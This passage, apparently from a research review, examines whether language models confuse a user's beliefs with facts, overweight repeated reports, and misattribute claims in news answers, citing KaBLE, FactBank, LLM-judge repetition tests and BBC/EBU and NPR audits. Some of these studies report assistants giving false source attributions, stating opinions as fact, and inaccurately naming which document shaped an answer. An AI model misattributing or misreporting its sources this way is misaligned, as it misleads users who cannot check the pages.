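Adding a sentence that told models not to fact-check improved every figure. For the positive belief expressions, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent, and the accuracy gap between true and false claims shrank from about 38 points to 14. One sentence can't teach a model to recognize beliefs, so the models that improved must already have been able to do much of the task.

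Some of the 32-point gain may come from a reminder in the instructions rather than from the ban itself. All three instructions mentioned "the user's stated belief," which reminds the model what the question is about. The version that left fact-checking optional raised accuracy on false claims by 8.5 points for the positive belief expressions, so the reminder may account for about a quarter of the gain. This still fits task confusion, since a reminder should help a model that has misread the question.

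A more serious objection is that the correct answer was always yes. An instruction not to check facts might make a model more agreeable, and an agreeable model would score well without working out what the user believed. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions in the list of options and found that the pattern remained, so the models were not just picking the first option. But a model that agrees with everything would also choose "yes" in any position. KaBLE's questions about James and Mary have the same weakness. In one type, James believes a claim and Mary does not, but the question is always about James.

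The averages also combine models that behave very differently. On false claims with "believe," Llama 3.3 70B was right 93 percent of the time with no added instruction, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, from a newer family, was right only 33 percent of the time. When told not to check facts, the Qwen model reached 96 percent. Its errors seem to come almost entirely from misunderstanding the task, unless the instruction just made it more inclined to agree. The same instruction raised the smallest Llama model from 25 to 66 percent. Without it, that model was right on only 41 percent of true claims, where checking the facts would have led to the correct answer. Some of its errors must therefore have another cause, most likely a missing ability.

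### What the attention experiment adds

Nguyen and Salim also looked for signs of fact-checking inside the models. Before a model produces its next token (a word or part of a word), it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that controls how much that token influences the result. When the user's claim was false, all ten models gave it more attention on average before wrong answers than before right ones. The difference was statistically significant in nine of them, even after allowing for the length of the claim.

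That could be a side effect of whatever caused the wrong answer. To test for a cause, the researchers reduced the attention that each answer token could give to the claim. A model first computes a score for each earlier token and then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The researchers changed the score for every token in the claim:

new score = old score + α, where α is negative

With α = −2, a claim token keeps about 14 percent of its weight relative to tokens outside the claim. The researchers chose α for each model using 50 questions and tested it on 450 others for each type of claim.

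In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy in confirming false beliefs from 59 to 71 percent. The researchers then ran a kind of check that the instruction experiment lacked, asking the same model whether the false claims were true. Its accuracy fell only from 83 to 80 percent, so the change had not merely made the model more likely to say yes.

No other model gained more than about 1 point on average, and the smallest Llama model got worse. Some of the larger models had little room to improve. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had plenty, as an instruction greatly improved its answers, but suppressing attention did not help, possibly because the change affected only the answer's direct use of the claim. The model had already processed the whole prompt, so tokens outside the claim could still carry information about it. The experiment shows that attention to the claim caused some errors in one model, but the cause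 in the others remains unclear.

### Finding who believes what in news text

KaBLE questions name the believer and state the belief in a single short sentence. In FactBank's news reports, a model has to find the events and sources itself before labeling anything. Murzaku and Rambow gave seven models from 2024 and early 2025 detailed instructions for this task. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds. An answer counted as correct only if the source, event and label all matched the answer key.

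The best system used DeepSeek R1, with a separate program to find the events. It scored 72.0 out of 100 overall, but only 25.3 on nested sources. The previous best overall score was 69.5, from a model trained on FactBank's own labels. OpenAI's o1 scored highest at labeling the author's own commitments, with 78.9. Nobody appears to have published a later language-model result on FactBank.

DeepSeek R1's score of 25.3 on nested sources partly reflects difficulty matching FactBank's conventions, not just difficulty working out who believed what. FactBank records a source as a single word, so the right name for "Trurit Inc." is "Inc." Murzaku and Rambow used GPT-4o to convert the models' answers to this format. Without the conversion, DeepSeek R1 would have scored 17.5. When the name matching had access to the correct sources, it scored 27.1. Naming differences therefore accounted for about 10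 points, and the score was still very low once they were removed.

Murzaku and Rambow then sorted 326 of the system's errors on nested sources. In 123 cases it gave the wrong source, most often the author instead of the person whose claim the author was passing on. In 77 it missed an event, such as an "acquisition" or a "construction." In the other 126, it either gave the wrong label or marked a word that FactBank does not count as an event. These two groups had 73 and 53 errors, but the paper's main text and appendix differ on which was larger.

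Missed and invented events make up 40 to 46 percent of the errors, but deciding whether a word like "construction" counts as an event has little to do with telling belief from truth. Only 16 to 22 percent of the errors were wrong labels, and some of those also reflect FactBank's conventions. For example, if Mary says that something will happen, FactBank labels the event "unknown" for Mary because it is in the future, though most readers would say she had committed herself to the claim. But a model that labels the purchase as certain in "Mary offered to buy an apple" has clearly misread the sentence.

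The 123 source errors are the best evidence here of a missing ability. A model that attributes a company's statement to the author has failed to track who made the claim, which is close to attribution loss. Task confusion is a less plausible explanation for these errors because the instructions explicitly told the models to identify nested sources and label each one's view. But Murzaku and Rambow sorted only the errors on nested sources. An analysis of the errors on the author's commitments would be more useful for judging summarizers, because it could show how often a model treats a claim the author only reported as one the author vouched for.

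### Beliefs that nobody states

Sometimes a reader has to infer a belief from what a person saw. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues used stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, either in front of the first character or in their absence. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John believes the book is in the," and the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the old and new locations.

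Of 41 downloadable models, 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for people. The models' average was 56.4 percent, only a little better than guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Because the models only had to finish a sentence, they couldn't have misread a question, so their errors suggest a real limit in ability. But most of these models were small and several years behind the best available. The task is also harder than KaBLE's, since John never says where he thinks the book is.

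Both people and models were also more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence contained "John thinks" than when it contained "John looks in." The word "thinks" therefore seems to suggest that John may be wrong. That could help a summarizer avoid reporting John's belief as fact, but it could also lead it to treat true beliefs as doubtful.

### Models released in 2026

The KaBLE error still appeared in Qwen 3.5, which came out in 2026. But nobody appears to have published KaBLE results for the closed 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Nguyen and Salim did not test any closed models and note that the leading ones may behave differently. Two studies from October 2026 tested some closed models, but on related questions rather than KaBLE.

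Jhang's comparison of hearsay with plain information shows that recent models discount hearsay unevenly. When new information made a statement less likely, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol lowered its probability by an average of 24.7 points if it had "learned" the information, but by only 16.5 if "someone said" it. When the information made the statement more likely, the average increases were 25.9 and 23.3 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also discounted hearsay more when it counted against a statement. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, these models would give too little weight to secondhand denials or too much to secondhand accusations.

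The other study, by Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, concerns what a speaker vouches for. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" might well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Asserting that it is raining conveys that the speaker believes it, and the speaker then denies believing it. Zheng and colleagues gave 200 sentences of this kind to 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Almost all the models treated them as less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do.

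The models also showed at least some grasp of the difference between vouching for a claim and repeating it. When a pupil read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and added that she didn't believe it, they accepted her words far more often than when she made the whole statement sincerely. With reasoning turned on, the difference averaged 53 points, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence.

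Zheng and colleagues doubt that the models were thinking about the speaker's state of mind. They asked the models what a person could say in various situations, and separately which situations could lead a person to say each sentence. The two sets of answers did not match. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku also mentioned Moore in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning, so they may have been applying a rule they remembered about a famous puzzle. Such a rule could be enough for a summarizer if the model also applied it to ordinary reports, but it would be less useful if applied only to sentences that resemble Moore's.

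### An experiment that would separate the explanations

When a user states a belief outright, task confusion explains the models' errors better than a missing ability does. Task confusion predicts both the reversal for "doubt" and the large gains from adding one sentence of instruction. Missing abilities probably explain more of the errors in the smallest models, in the stories about moved objects, and in tracking nested sources through news text.

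A better experiment would need some questions whose correct answer is no, and claims the model cannot check. It could use the following items. The last two columns show the answers that two kinds of faulty model would give.

| The user says he believes that | He asks whether he believes that | Correct answer | A model that checks the facts | A model that always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Berlin Wall fell in 1979 | it fell in 1979 | Yes | No | Yes |
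| the Berlin Wall fell in 1979 | it fell in 1989 | No | Yes | Yes |
| the Harnwick plant leaked | it leaked | Yes | Undeterminable | Yes |
| the Harnwick plant leaked | it did not leak | No | Undeterminable | Yes |

Researchers would run every item with and without an instruction not to check facts. If a model's errors came from task confusion, they would follow the fourth column and largely disappear with the instruction. If the instruction merely made the model agreeable, the model would start getting the second and fourth rows wrong in the way the last column shows. A model that could not tell what the user believed would keep making errors on the Harnwick items even with the instruction, even though those items contain no fact to confuse with the belief. Present evidence suggests that Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B's errors would prove to be task confusion and that the smallest Llama model would fail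 with or without the instruction.

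## Whether models treat repetition as confirmation

A model that keeps track of who believes what can still overcount evidence if it favors a claim because the claim's text appears more often. This tendency is called repetition bias. A summarizer with this bias would become more confident that there was a leak at Harnwick with each reprint of the wire story, even though each reprint adds almost no evidence (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

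The bias is hard to measure in ordinary news because one more article can bring more text, another outlet's name and new information at once. Experimenters therefore add one of these at a time and hold the others fixed.

### One account, two tables

Schuster and colleagues gave 13 downloadable models conflicting claims about invented people, buildings and events, so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The models came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in a single entry. In one pair, the first table listed Sarah Kim's birth date as October 15, 1986, and the second listed it as August 14, 1987. The model had to answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They ran every pair in both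 orders because many models favor one position regardless of its content.

The researchers then attributed the tables to invented government offices, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts. They defined a model's source preference as the change this made:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives the October date a probability of 50 percent when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70 percent when the October table comes from a civil registry and the other from a social media account, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the original 50 percent removes any preference the model had for the date itself.

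Averaged over 7,440 pairs, the models' preferences formed a consistent ranking, with government first, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect. When asked outright which source was more credible, the models usually gave the same ranking more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons a model's stated preference was the opposite of its choices.

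To test repetition, the researchers set one government table against social media in three ways. The last column of the results table gives the average change in source preference from a baseline with one table on each side.

| Social media side | Copies of the table | Accounts named | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, one table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| One account, the same table twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 points |
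| Two accounts credited on one table | 1 | 2 | 6.2 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media version when they saw two copies of the table, whether the copies came from two accounts or one. They kept the government's version when they saw one copy credited to two accounts.

The second row reveals a mistake, because an account that posts the same table twice adds no new information. The first row alone would not prove one, since two accounts with separate information could together outweigh one office. Comparing the rows also separates the effect of text from the effect of a majority. When two accounts agree, giving each its own copy of the table adds about 28 points. When the table already appears twice, crediting the second copy to a different account adds only about 4. We would expect roughly the opposite pattern if the model were counting how many accounts agree.

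Source names still had some influence. Repeating a table with no source could make models prefer it to a table with a named source, but repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source.

The experiment used exact repeats in a format that few people would send to a chatbot, and the models had to pick a letter without reasoning first. A model writing freely could have said that the two records disagree about Sarah Kim's birthday. But when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered," most models seldom chose it. The results show a weakness in models from 2024 and 2025, but not how far it extends to later ones.

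### When every report agrees

Schuster's models always had a rival claim to consider, but a system checking a rumor may find only one claim, repeated by several outlets. Metales and colleagues searched a news sample for copies and found 12,243 clusters of matching articles. Most of these, 7,550, covered just two outlets, and 165 covered more than ten.

The researchers then tested four LLM judges, which are language models used to decide whether a claim is true. The main test used 80 false claims about invented people. Each judge saw a claim alone or with one or more short reports from invented outlets, and answered "True" or "False." Without a report, no judge accepted more than 1 percent of the claims. The table shows the percentage accepted in the other conditions.

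| What the judge saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they reprint one wire story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
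| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |

Two more reprints raised the share of claims accepted by Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, from 6 to 71 percent. They raised the share for phi4, which has 14 billion, from 21 to 90 percent. Both models still accepted every claim they had accepted on one report. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 percent of the claims on a single report, so reprints could hardly raise its rate. Removing copies would not stop it from accepting claims too readily.

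The people were invented, so the judges could not tell which claims were false, and they accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as false ones. The acceptance rates therefore do not measure skill at detecting lies. The change between the first two rows counts against Llama 3.2 and phi4 because the evidence stayed the same.

A sensible judge might be unsure about a claim after one unverified report. When the researchers allowed "Unsure" as an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89 percent of the claims after one report and accepted the other 11 percent. After three identical reports, it accepted 59 percent. When it had to answer "True" or "False," its acceptance rate rose only from 64 to 76 percent, as the table shows, and that rise was too small to rule out chance. Forcing a choice had apparently hidden most of the effect on Pro. Repetition had a similar effect on phi4, whose acceptance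 rate rose from 33 to 96 percent.

### What each judge responded to

The rows with three reports help separate the effect of the number of reports from the effects of varied outlets and wording. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three reports came from one outlet, so its acceptance depended on the outlet names. Phi4's acceptance rose from 21 to 62 percent when one outlet repeated its report, and to 90 percent when the copies came from three outlets, so both the number of reports and the variety of outlets mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate hardly depended on the number of reports or the variety of outlets, but it rose to 100 percent when the three reports had different wording.

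Different wording is only weak evidence that reports were produced separately, especially now that any language model can write ten versions of a false story in a minute. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100 to 36 percent when a note was included saying that the differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, but phi4's acceptance was still 99 percent with the same note.

A judge can also respond to information about sources without weighing it correctly. If three reprints count as one report, a judge told about the copying should return to its acceptance rate for one report. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that rate was 64 percent, but with the note it fell to zero. Pro also rejected every true claim about invented people that carried the note. A table that only listed the same wire story as the origin of each report had almost the same effect. Pro seems to have treated shared origin as a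 sign that the story was false. When it could answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is far more defensible. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance rate.

The two smaller judges both accepted fewer claims with ten identical reports than with three, so they weren't simply adding up reports either. Prompt length does not explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93 percent of claims when the researchers mixed three copies with seven unrelated reports. Phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted fewer claims when identical text appeared under the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News. The match may have looked suspicious because rival outlets rarely publish the same words, but the experiment can't establish this.

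Knowledge from training gave some protection. For false versions of well-known facts, three copies raised phi4's acceptance rate from 7 to 24 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6 to 16 percent. The danger is greatest for claims a model knows nothing about, like the one about Harnwick.

Each figure in the table rests on 80 claims and could be off by as much as 11 points. The reports were single sentences about unknown people in unknown outlets, so the percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for a working fact-checker. The differently worded reports also weren't based on any reporting, so the experiment doesn't show how much any judge would respond to real independent confirmation.

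### Paraphrases and distinct documents

Naphade compared repetition with documents that differ in content. GroupQA, the test set built for this purpose, has 1,635 yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" It pairs them with 15,058 passages from web searches, about nine per question, split almost evenly between yes and no. Two language models labeled which side each passage took, and a manual check of 100 labels found 99 correct.

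For 200 randomly chosen questions, Naphade first recorded the model's answer without documents, then supplied documents that all supported the opposite answer. In one condition the documents were distinct passages, and in the other they were another language model's paraphrases of a single passage. The table gives the share of answers that changed, or "flipped," and the average number of documents it took to flip them.

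| Model | Flipped, distinct | Flipped, paraphrased | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The flip rates support the conclusion that a paraphrase of a passage can change an answer that the original passage did not. This happened in all four models, and it is a mistake by the standard of the second view, because a paraphrase adds no evidence. The flip rates were also 6 to 12 points higher for paraphrases than for distinct passages, but that comparison is less reliable.

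GroupQA averages only about 4.6 passages per side of a question, while Naphade counted flips with up to ten documents. If the distinct passages ran out after four or five and the paraphrases continued to ten, the paraphrases had more chances to change an answer. The distinct passages may also have been poor evidence, because the labeling models rated about three quarters of all passages as weak and different web pages can draw on the same source.

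Distinct passages needed fewer documents on average, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were more effective, because each average covers only the answers that flipped, and the two conditions flipped different numbers of answers. Suppose distinct passages flip 60 answers out of 100, all with the first document, while paraphrases flip the same 60 with the first document and ten more with the sixth. The paraphrases then need about 1.7 documents on average and the distinct passages need 1, even though the paraphrases are no slower on any question.

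Counting flips at each step gives better evidence of how quickly distinct passages work. For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct passages changed more answers than paraphrases when there were only one or two documents, but paraphrases changed more as the number of documents grew. Together, the figures suggest that varied evidence has a quick effect that soon levels off, while repetition keeps changing the remaining answers.

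An opposing document weakens the effect. When the prompt began with one passage on each side, models changed their answers less often, and the effect of extra paraphrases faded sooner. Distinct passages then had more influence than paraphrases on Llama 3.1 70B, but paraphrases still had more influence on some of the smaller models. This helps somewhat in the Harnwick case, where the inspector disagrees with the wire story, if the search step returns her article.

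Asking the models to reason step by step after their first answer barely changed the probabilities. Asking them which document mattered most didn't help much either. Naphade removed each document in turn to find the one with the greatest effect, and Llama 3.1 70B had named that document for only 26 percent of questions. Users can't put much trust in such a model's answer about whether it relied on the reprints.

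### How people compare

The psychologists Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported in 1977 that people rate statements they have encountered before as more likely to be true than new ones, which is now called the illusory truth effect. According to *CogBias* (2026), a later meta-analysis put its size at about half a standard deviation, a medium effect, and other research found it even for statements that contradicted what people knew. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Begg and others in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source, much as it did in the models Schuster's team tested.

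The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. People also mistake the ease for a sign of popularity. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion from Its Familiarity* (2007), Weaver and colleagues found that when one member of a group repeated an opinion, listeners judged it to be more common in the group, even if they knew the same person had spoken each time.

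People in Yousif, Aboody and Keil's study were also insensitive to where agreement comes from. One expert cited four times had about 87 percent of the effect of four different experts. In Schuster's experiment with models, one account repeated had about 89 percent of the effect of two separate accounts. The figures are this close partly by luck, since the studies measured different things, but both people and models gave repeated testimony most of the weight of separate testimony.

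The resemblance does not show that the cause is the same. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four small models rate posts they had already seen in a simulated news feed. If repetition affects judgments of truth in particular, it should raise ratings of truth but not other ratings. Gemma-3-4b fitted that pattern. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated posts higher on everything, which looks more like a general preference for familiar posts. Llama-3.1-8B rated them slightly truer but lower on some other qualities, and GPT-5-nano was mildly skeptical of them. If all four models responded to repetition as people do, their ratings should have followed the same pattern.

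People also have ways of recognizing shared sources that these experiments remove. A Harnwick resident who hears the rumor from a fifth neighbor may know that all five drink in the same bar and could all have heard it from the same person. A model usually has only the text in its prompt and perhaps the names of the outlets.

### Whether newer models still do it

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested much stronger models. For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote short fictional scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is. The researchers first repeated a report, then had another speaker pass on the record behind it, and finally gave that speaker a separate record. The table shows how many percentage points each step moved the model's choices in the 300 most closely matched scenarios.

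| Model | Same report repeated | Another speaker, same record | Another speaker, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |

A model that weighed evidence well would have figures near zero in the first two columns and a clearly positive one in the third. GPT-5.4 comes close. All five models responded most to the separate record, a marked change from the older models in Schuster's experiment. But Claude Opus 4.7 still gave considerable weight to repetition alone. GPT-6 Sol moved 23 points the other way, apparently treating a repeated report as a reason for doubt. That is also an error, because repeating a statement doesn't make an honest witness less reliable.

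The models made these errors even though they could identify where the reports originated. When Zhang and colleagues asked them directly, all five answered correctly at least 97 percent of the time. The medical study *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same gap, with models giving too much credit to further evidence from a single trial even when they recognize that it comes from the same trial. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found an extreme version on logic problems, where models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the proposed answers that they had correctly judged invalid when asked separately.

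The weight a model gives to sources' independence can also depend on what else is in the prompt. When another part of Zhang's test also varied the sources' track records and the quality of their evidence, independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than 1 point, while track records moved them by 94 points. A system built on that model might count sources properly in a simple case but ignore their independence once one of them has a better record.

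In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) set a problem in which two sources each produce three reports about a hidden fact, and any single report is right 65 percent of the time. They varied how much the three reports from one source depend on each other, from not at all to completely. The prompt stated the relevant probabilities, so Bayes' rule gives an exact answer for every case.

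Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of that answer in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. As the second view requires, they gave three fully dependent reports the weight of one report, three independent reports the weight of three, and partly dependent reports the right weight in between.

Other models overcounted badly on the same task. When the three reports were completely dependent, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5-32B gave them 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B gave them 5.5. Starting from even odds, one report that is right 65 percent of the time justifies a probability of 65 percent. A weight of 2.9 raises it to about 86 percent and a weight of 5.5 to about 97 percent. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the starting odds.

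The models differed in how much they could reason before answering as well as in capability, so the results don't establish that the bias disappears as models become more capable. Opus and Sol reasoned at a low setting, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning turned off. In a follow-up with a different answer instruction, Haiku's average response shrank from 189 tokens to 15, and its exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Some of Opus and Sol's advantage may therefore come from working through the sum, which Haiku might also do if allowed.

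The prompts also included information about how much the reports depended on one another, which newspapers and pages of search results don't provide. In a further test, Shao and colleagues replaced the figures for dependence with a description in words, at one of four levels. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Most of the other answers were not necessarily mistakes, since nobody could calculate the exact figure from the words alone. When three lightly dependent reports agreed, Opus gave them a weight of 1.86, slightly more than the 1.70 that the full information justified.

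### What would settle the question

A fair test has to give the model some information about where reports come from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule that sees only the reports and their general accuracy can be right about both copies and independent reports. Suppose two reports agree, each source is right 80 percent of the time, and the odds start out even. If the second report is a copy, the probability that they are right is 80 percent. If it is independent, the probability is:

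0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94 percent

The two prompts look identical, so the model must give the same answer to both. An answer of 87 percent would be 7 points off in each case, and any other answer would be further off in one of them. A researcher who hides the origin of the reports can't fairly call either 80 or 94 percent a mistake.

The test also has to separate the effect of added evidence from the effect of added text. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) does this with three versions of each prompt. The basic version contains three records. The second has six, including copies, and the third has six with distinct evidence in place of the copies. The two longer versions have the same amount of visible evidence text, so if copies raise a model's confidence as much as distinct evidence does, the extra text is probably responsible.

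Researchers could find out whether the bias fades with ability by running such a test on several sizes and generations of one model family, with reasoning on and off. They would need ordinary news articles whose origins a careful reader could work out from bylines, agency credits and quotations. Comparing Llama 3.2 with Claude Opus 5.5 can't show whether ability reduces the bias, because the two differ in maker, training, size and reasoning, and no study has given them the same task.

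If copies sway more capable models less, that may be because those models respond less to all documents. Across ten Llama and Qwen models, Naphade found that larger ones generally changed their answers less in response to documents of any kind. A model that ignored all documents would have no repetition bias, but it would be useless for finding out what happened. The bias would have faded only if the more capable models stayed at 25 percent when two websites repeated the angler's story about dead fish, and still rose to 75 percent when the plant worker and the chemistry teacher came forward separately.

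## Failures in news summaries and search answers

In the repetition experiments, researchers chose every report that the models read. A news assistant or search engine picks its own pages from the open web, and many users never look at them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The rest depend on the answer itself to learn who made a claim. *Trust in news hits record low* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that 10 percent of people in the Reuters Institute's international survey use AI chatbots for news, up 3 percentage points in a year. In Britain, one in five people use some kind of AI tool for news, according to a survey by the regulator Ofcom reported in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026).

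### What 22 broadcasters found

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is the broadest test of news answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They chose questions their audiences had asked, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "Where is Elon Musk from?", and began each with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 of the answers.

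| What the journalists rated | Answers with significant issues | Lowest broadcaster | Highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the below | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| Opinion added to the broadcaster's reporting | 6% | 2% | 15% |

The 45 percent figure is a poor measure of attribution loss, because sourcing problems affected far more answers than any other problem. Often an answer had no link, or the linked page did not contain the claim. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 15 to 24 percent for the other three. In 54 percent of Gemini's answers, the journalists found phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with a link to another outlet or no link at all. These answers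 gave a false attribution rather than omitting one. The test may have encouraged this, as the researchers suspect that Gemini was reacting to the request to use the broadcaster's sources, which few ordinary users would make.

The row for opinion presented as fact, which represents about 160 answers, comes closest to measuring attribution loss. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot said that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history." It took those words from the politician Alexandr Vondra, who said them in an interview. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had disputed it.

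The same row includes opinions credited to the wrong party. Copilot attributed to the German broadcaster ZDF a finding about climate change and forest fires that came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, an error SVT called "deeply troubling." Both assistants credited the broadcaster with the views of people it had quoted. The best system in Murzaku and Rambow's tests often made the same mistake.

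Six percent is probably too low for questions on which people disagree, because the total includes answers with no opinions to misreport, such as one about where Elon Musk comes from. If opinions mattered in only four out of ten answers, the rate among those answers would be 15 percent. The spread between broadcasters is another reason to treat the figure with caution. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, so the lowest and highest rates correspond to roughly one answer and twenty. Some of that difference may reflect stricter journalists rather than worse answers.

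The study did not count dropped hedges separately, but it includes clear examples. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the United States Geological Survey's model gave a 35 percent probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the agency had estimated the toll "could exceed 10,000," naming the source but omitting the probability. Belem and colleagues' rewriting tests suggest that such shifts are common. Their rates are much higher than 6 percent partly because they counted any noticeable change in a single sentence, in either direction, while the journalists marked only problems they considered significant.

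The BBC ran an earlier round alone, which gives some idea of the trend. Digital Content Next (2025) reports that 51 percent of answers in that round had significant issues and 91 percent had at least some. In the BBC's part of the second round, 37 percent had significant issues. The share with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12 to 3 percent. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. But the BBC had switched from mostly paid products to free ones, and some definitions had changed. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, so a new generation of model can't explain its improvement.

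The BBC normally blocks AI companies from its websites, but Press Gazette reports that it lifted the block for the first round of tests and then restored it. With the block in place, a user who asks the same question may get an answer drawn from whichever pages remain open.

The EBU was still citing the 45 percent figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), though the figure is based on models that are now well out of date.

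### Tests built on false stories

A more recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July 2026 the researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines. They also collected the AI summaries that three of those engines place above their links.

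The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened by correcting the claim, accurately assessed the premise or its sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. All six chatbots debunked the monastery story. The AI summaries debunked a smaller majority of the stories overall. Google's summaries usually succeeded, Microsoft Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. These three results are partly based on different questions, because Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 and Bing for fewer than half.

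NPR also compared the AI products with ordinary lists of links. A first page of results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the false story uncritically. In this comparison, an AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often than the pages of links, even though a page needed only one good link to pass. AI summaries failed more often than the pages of links.

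A chatbot may be a better place to start checking a rumor than a plain search, partly because it can comment on where a claim came from, as the second view requires. When asked how many people had signed a petition in Taiwan demanding the president's resignation, ChatGPT replied that the figures "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts."

The test cannot show how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use. Every story in it was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything it was asked about would have scored 100 percent. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use, and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links. The first objection is a fair criticism of the error rates, but it does not affect the comparison with search, which used the same questions.

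Results also vary by product and subject. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53 percent of the time.

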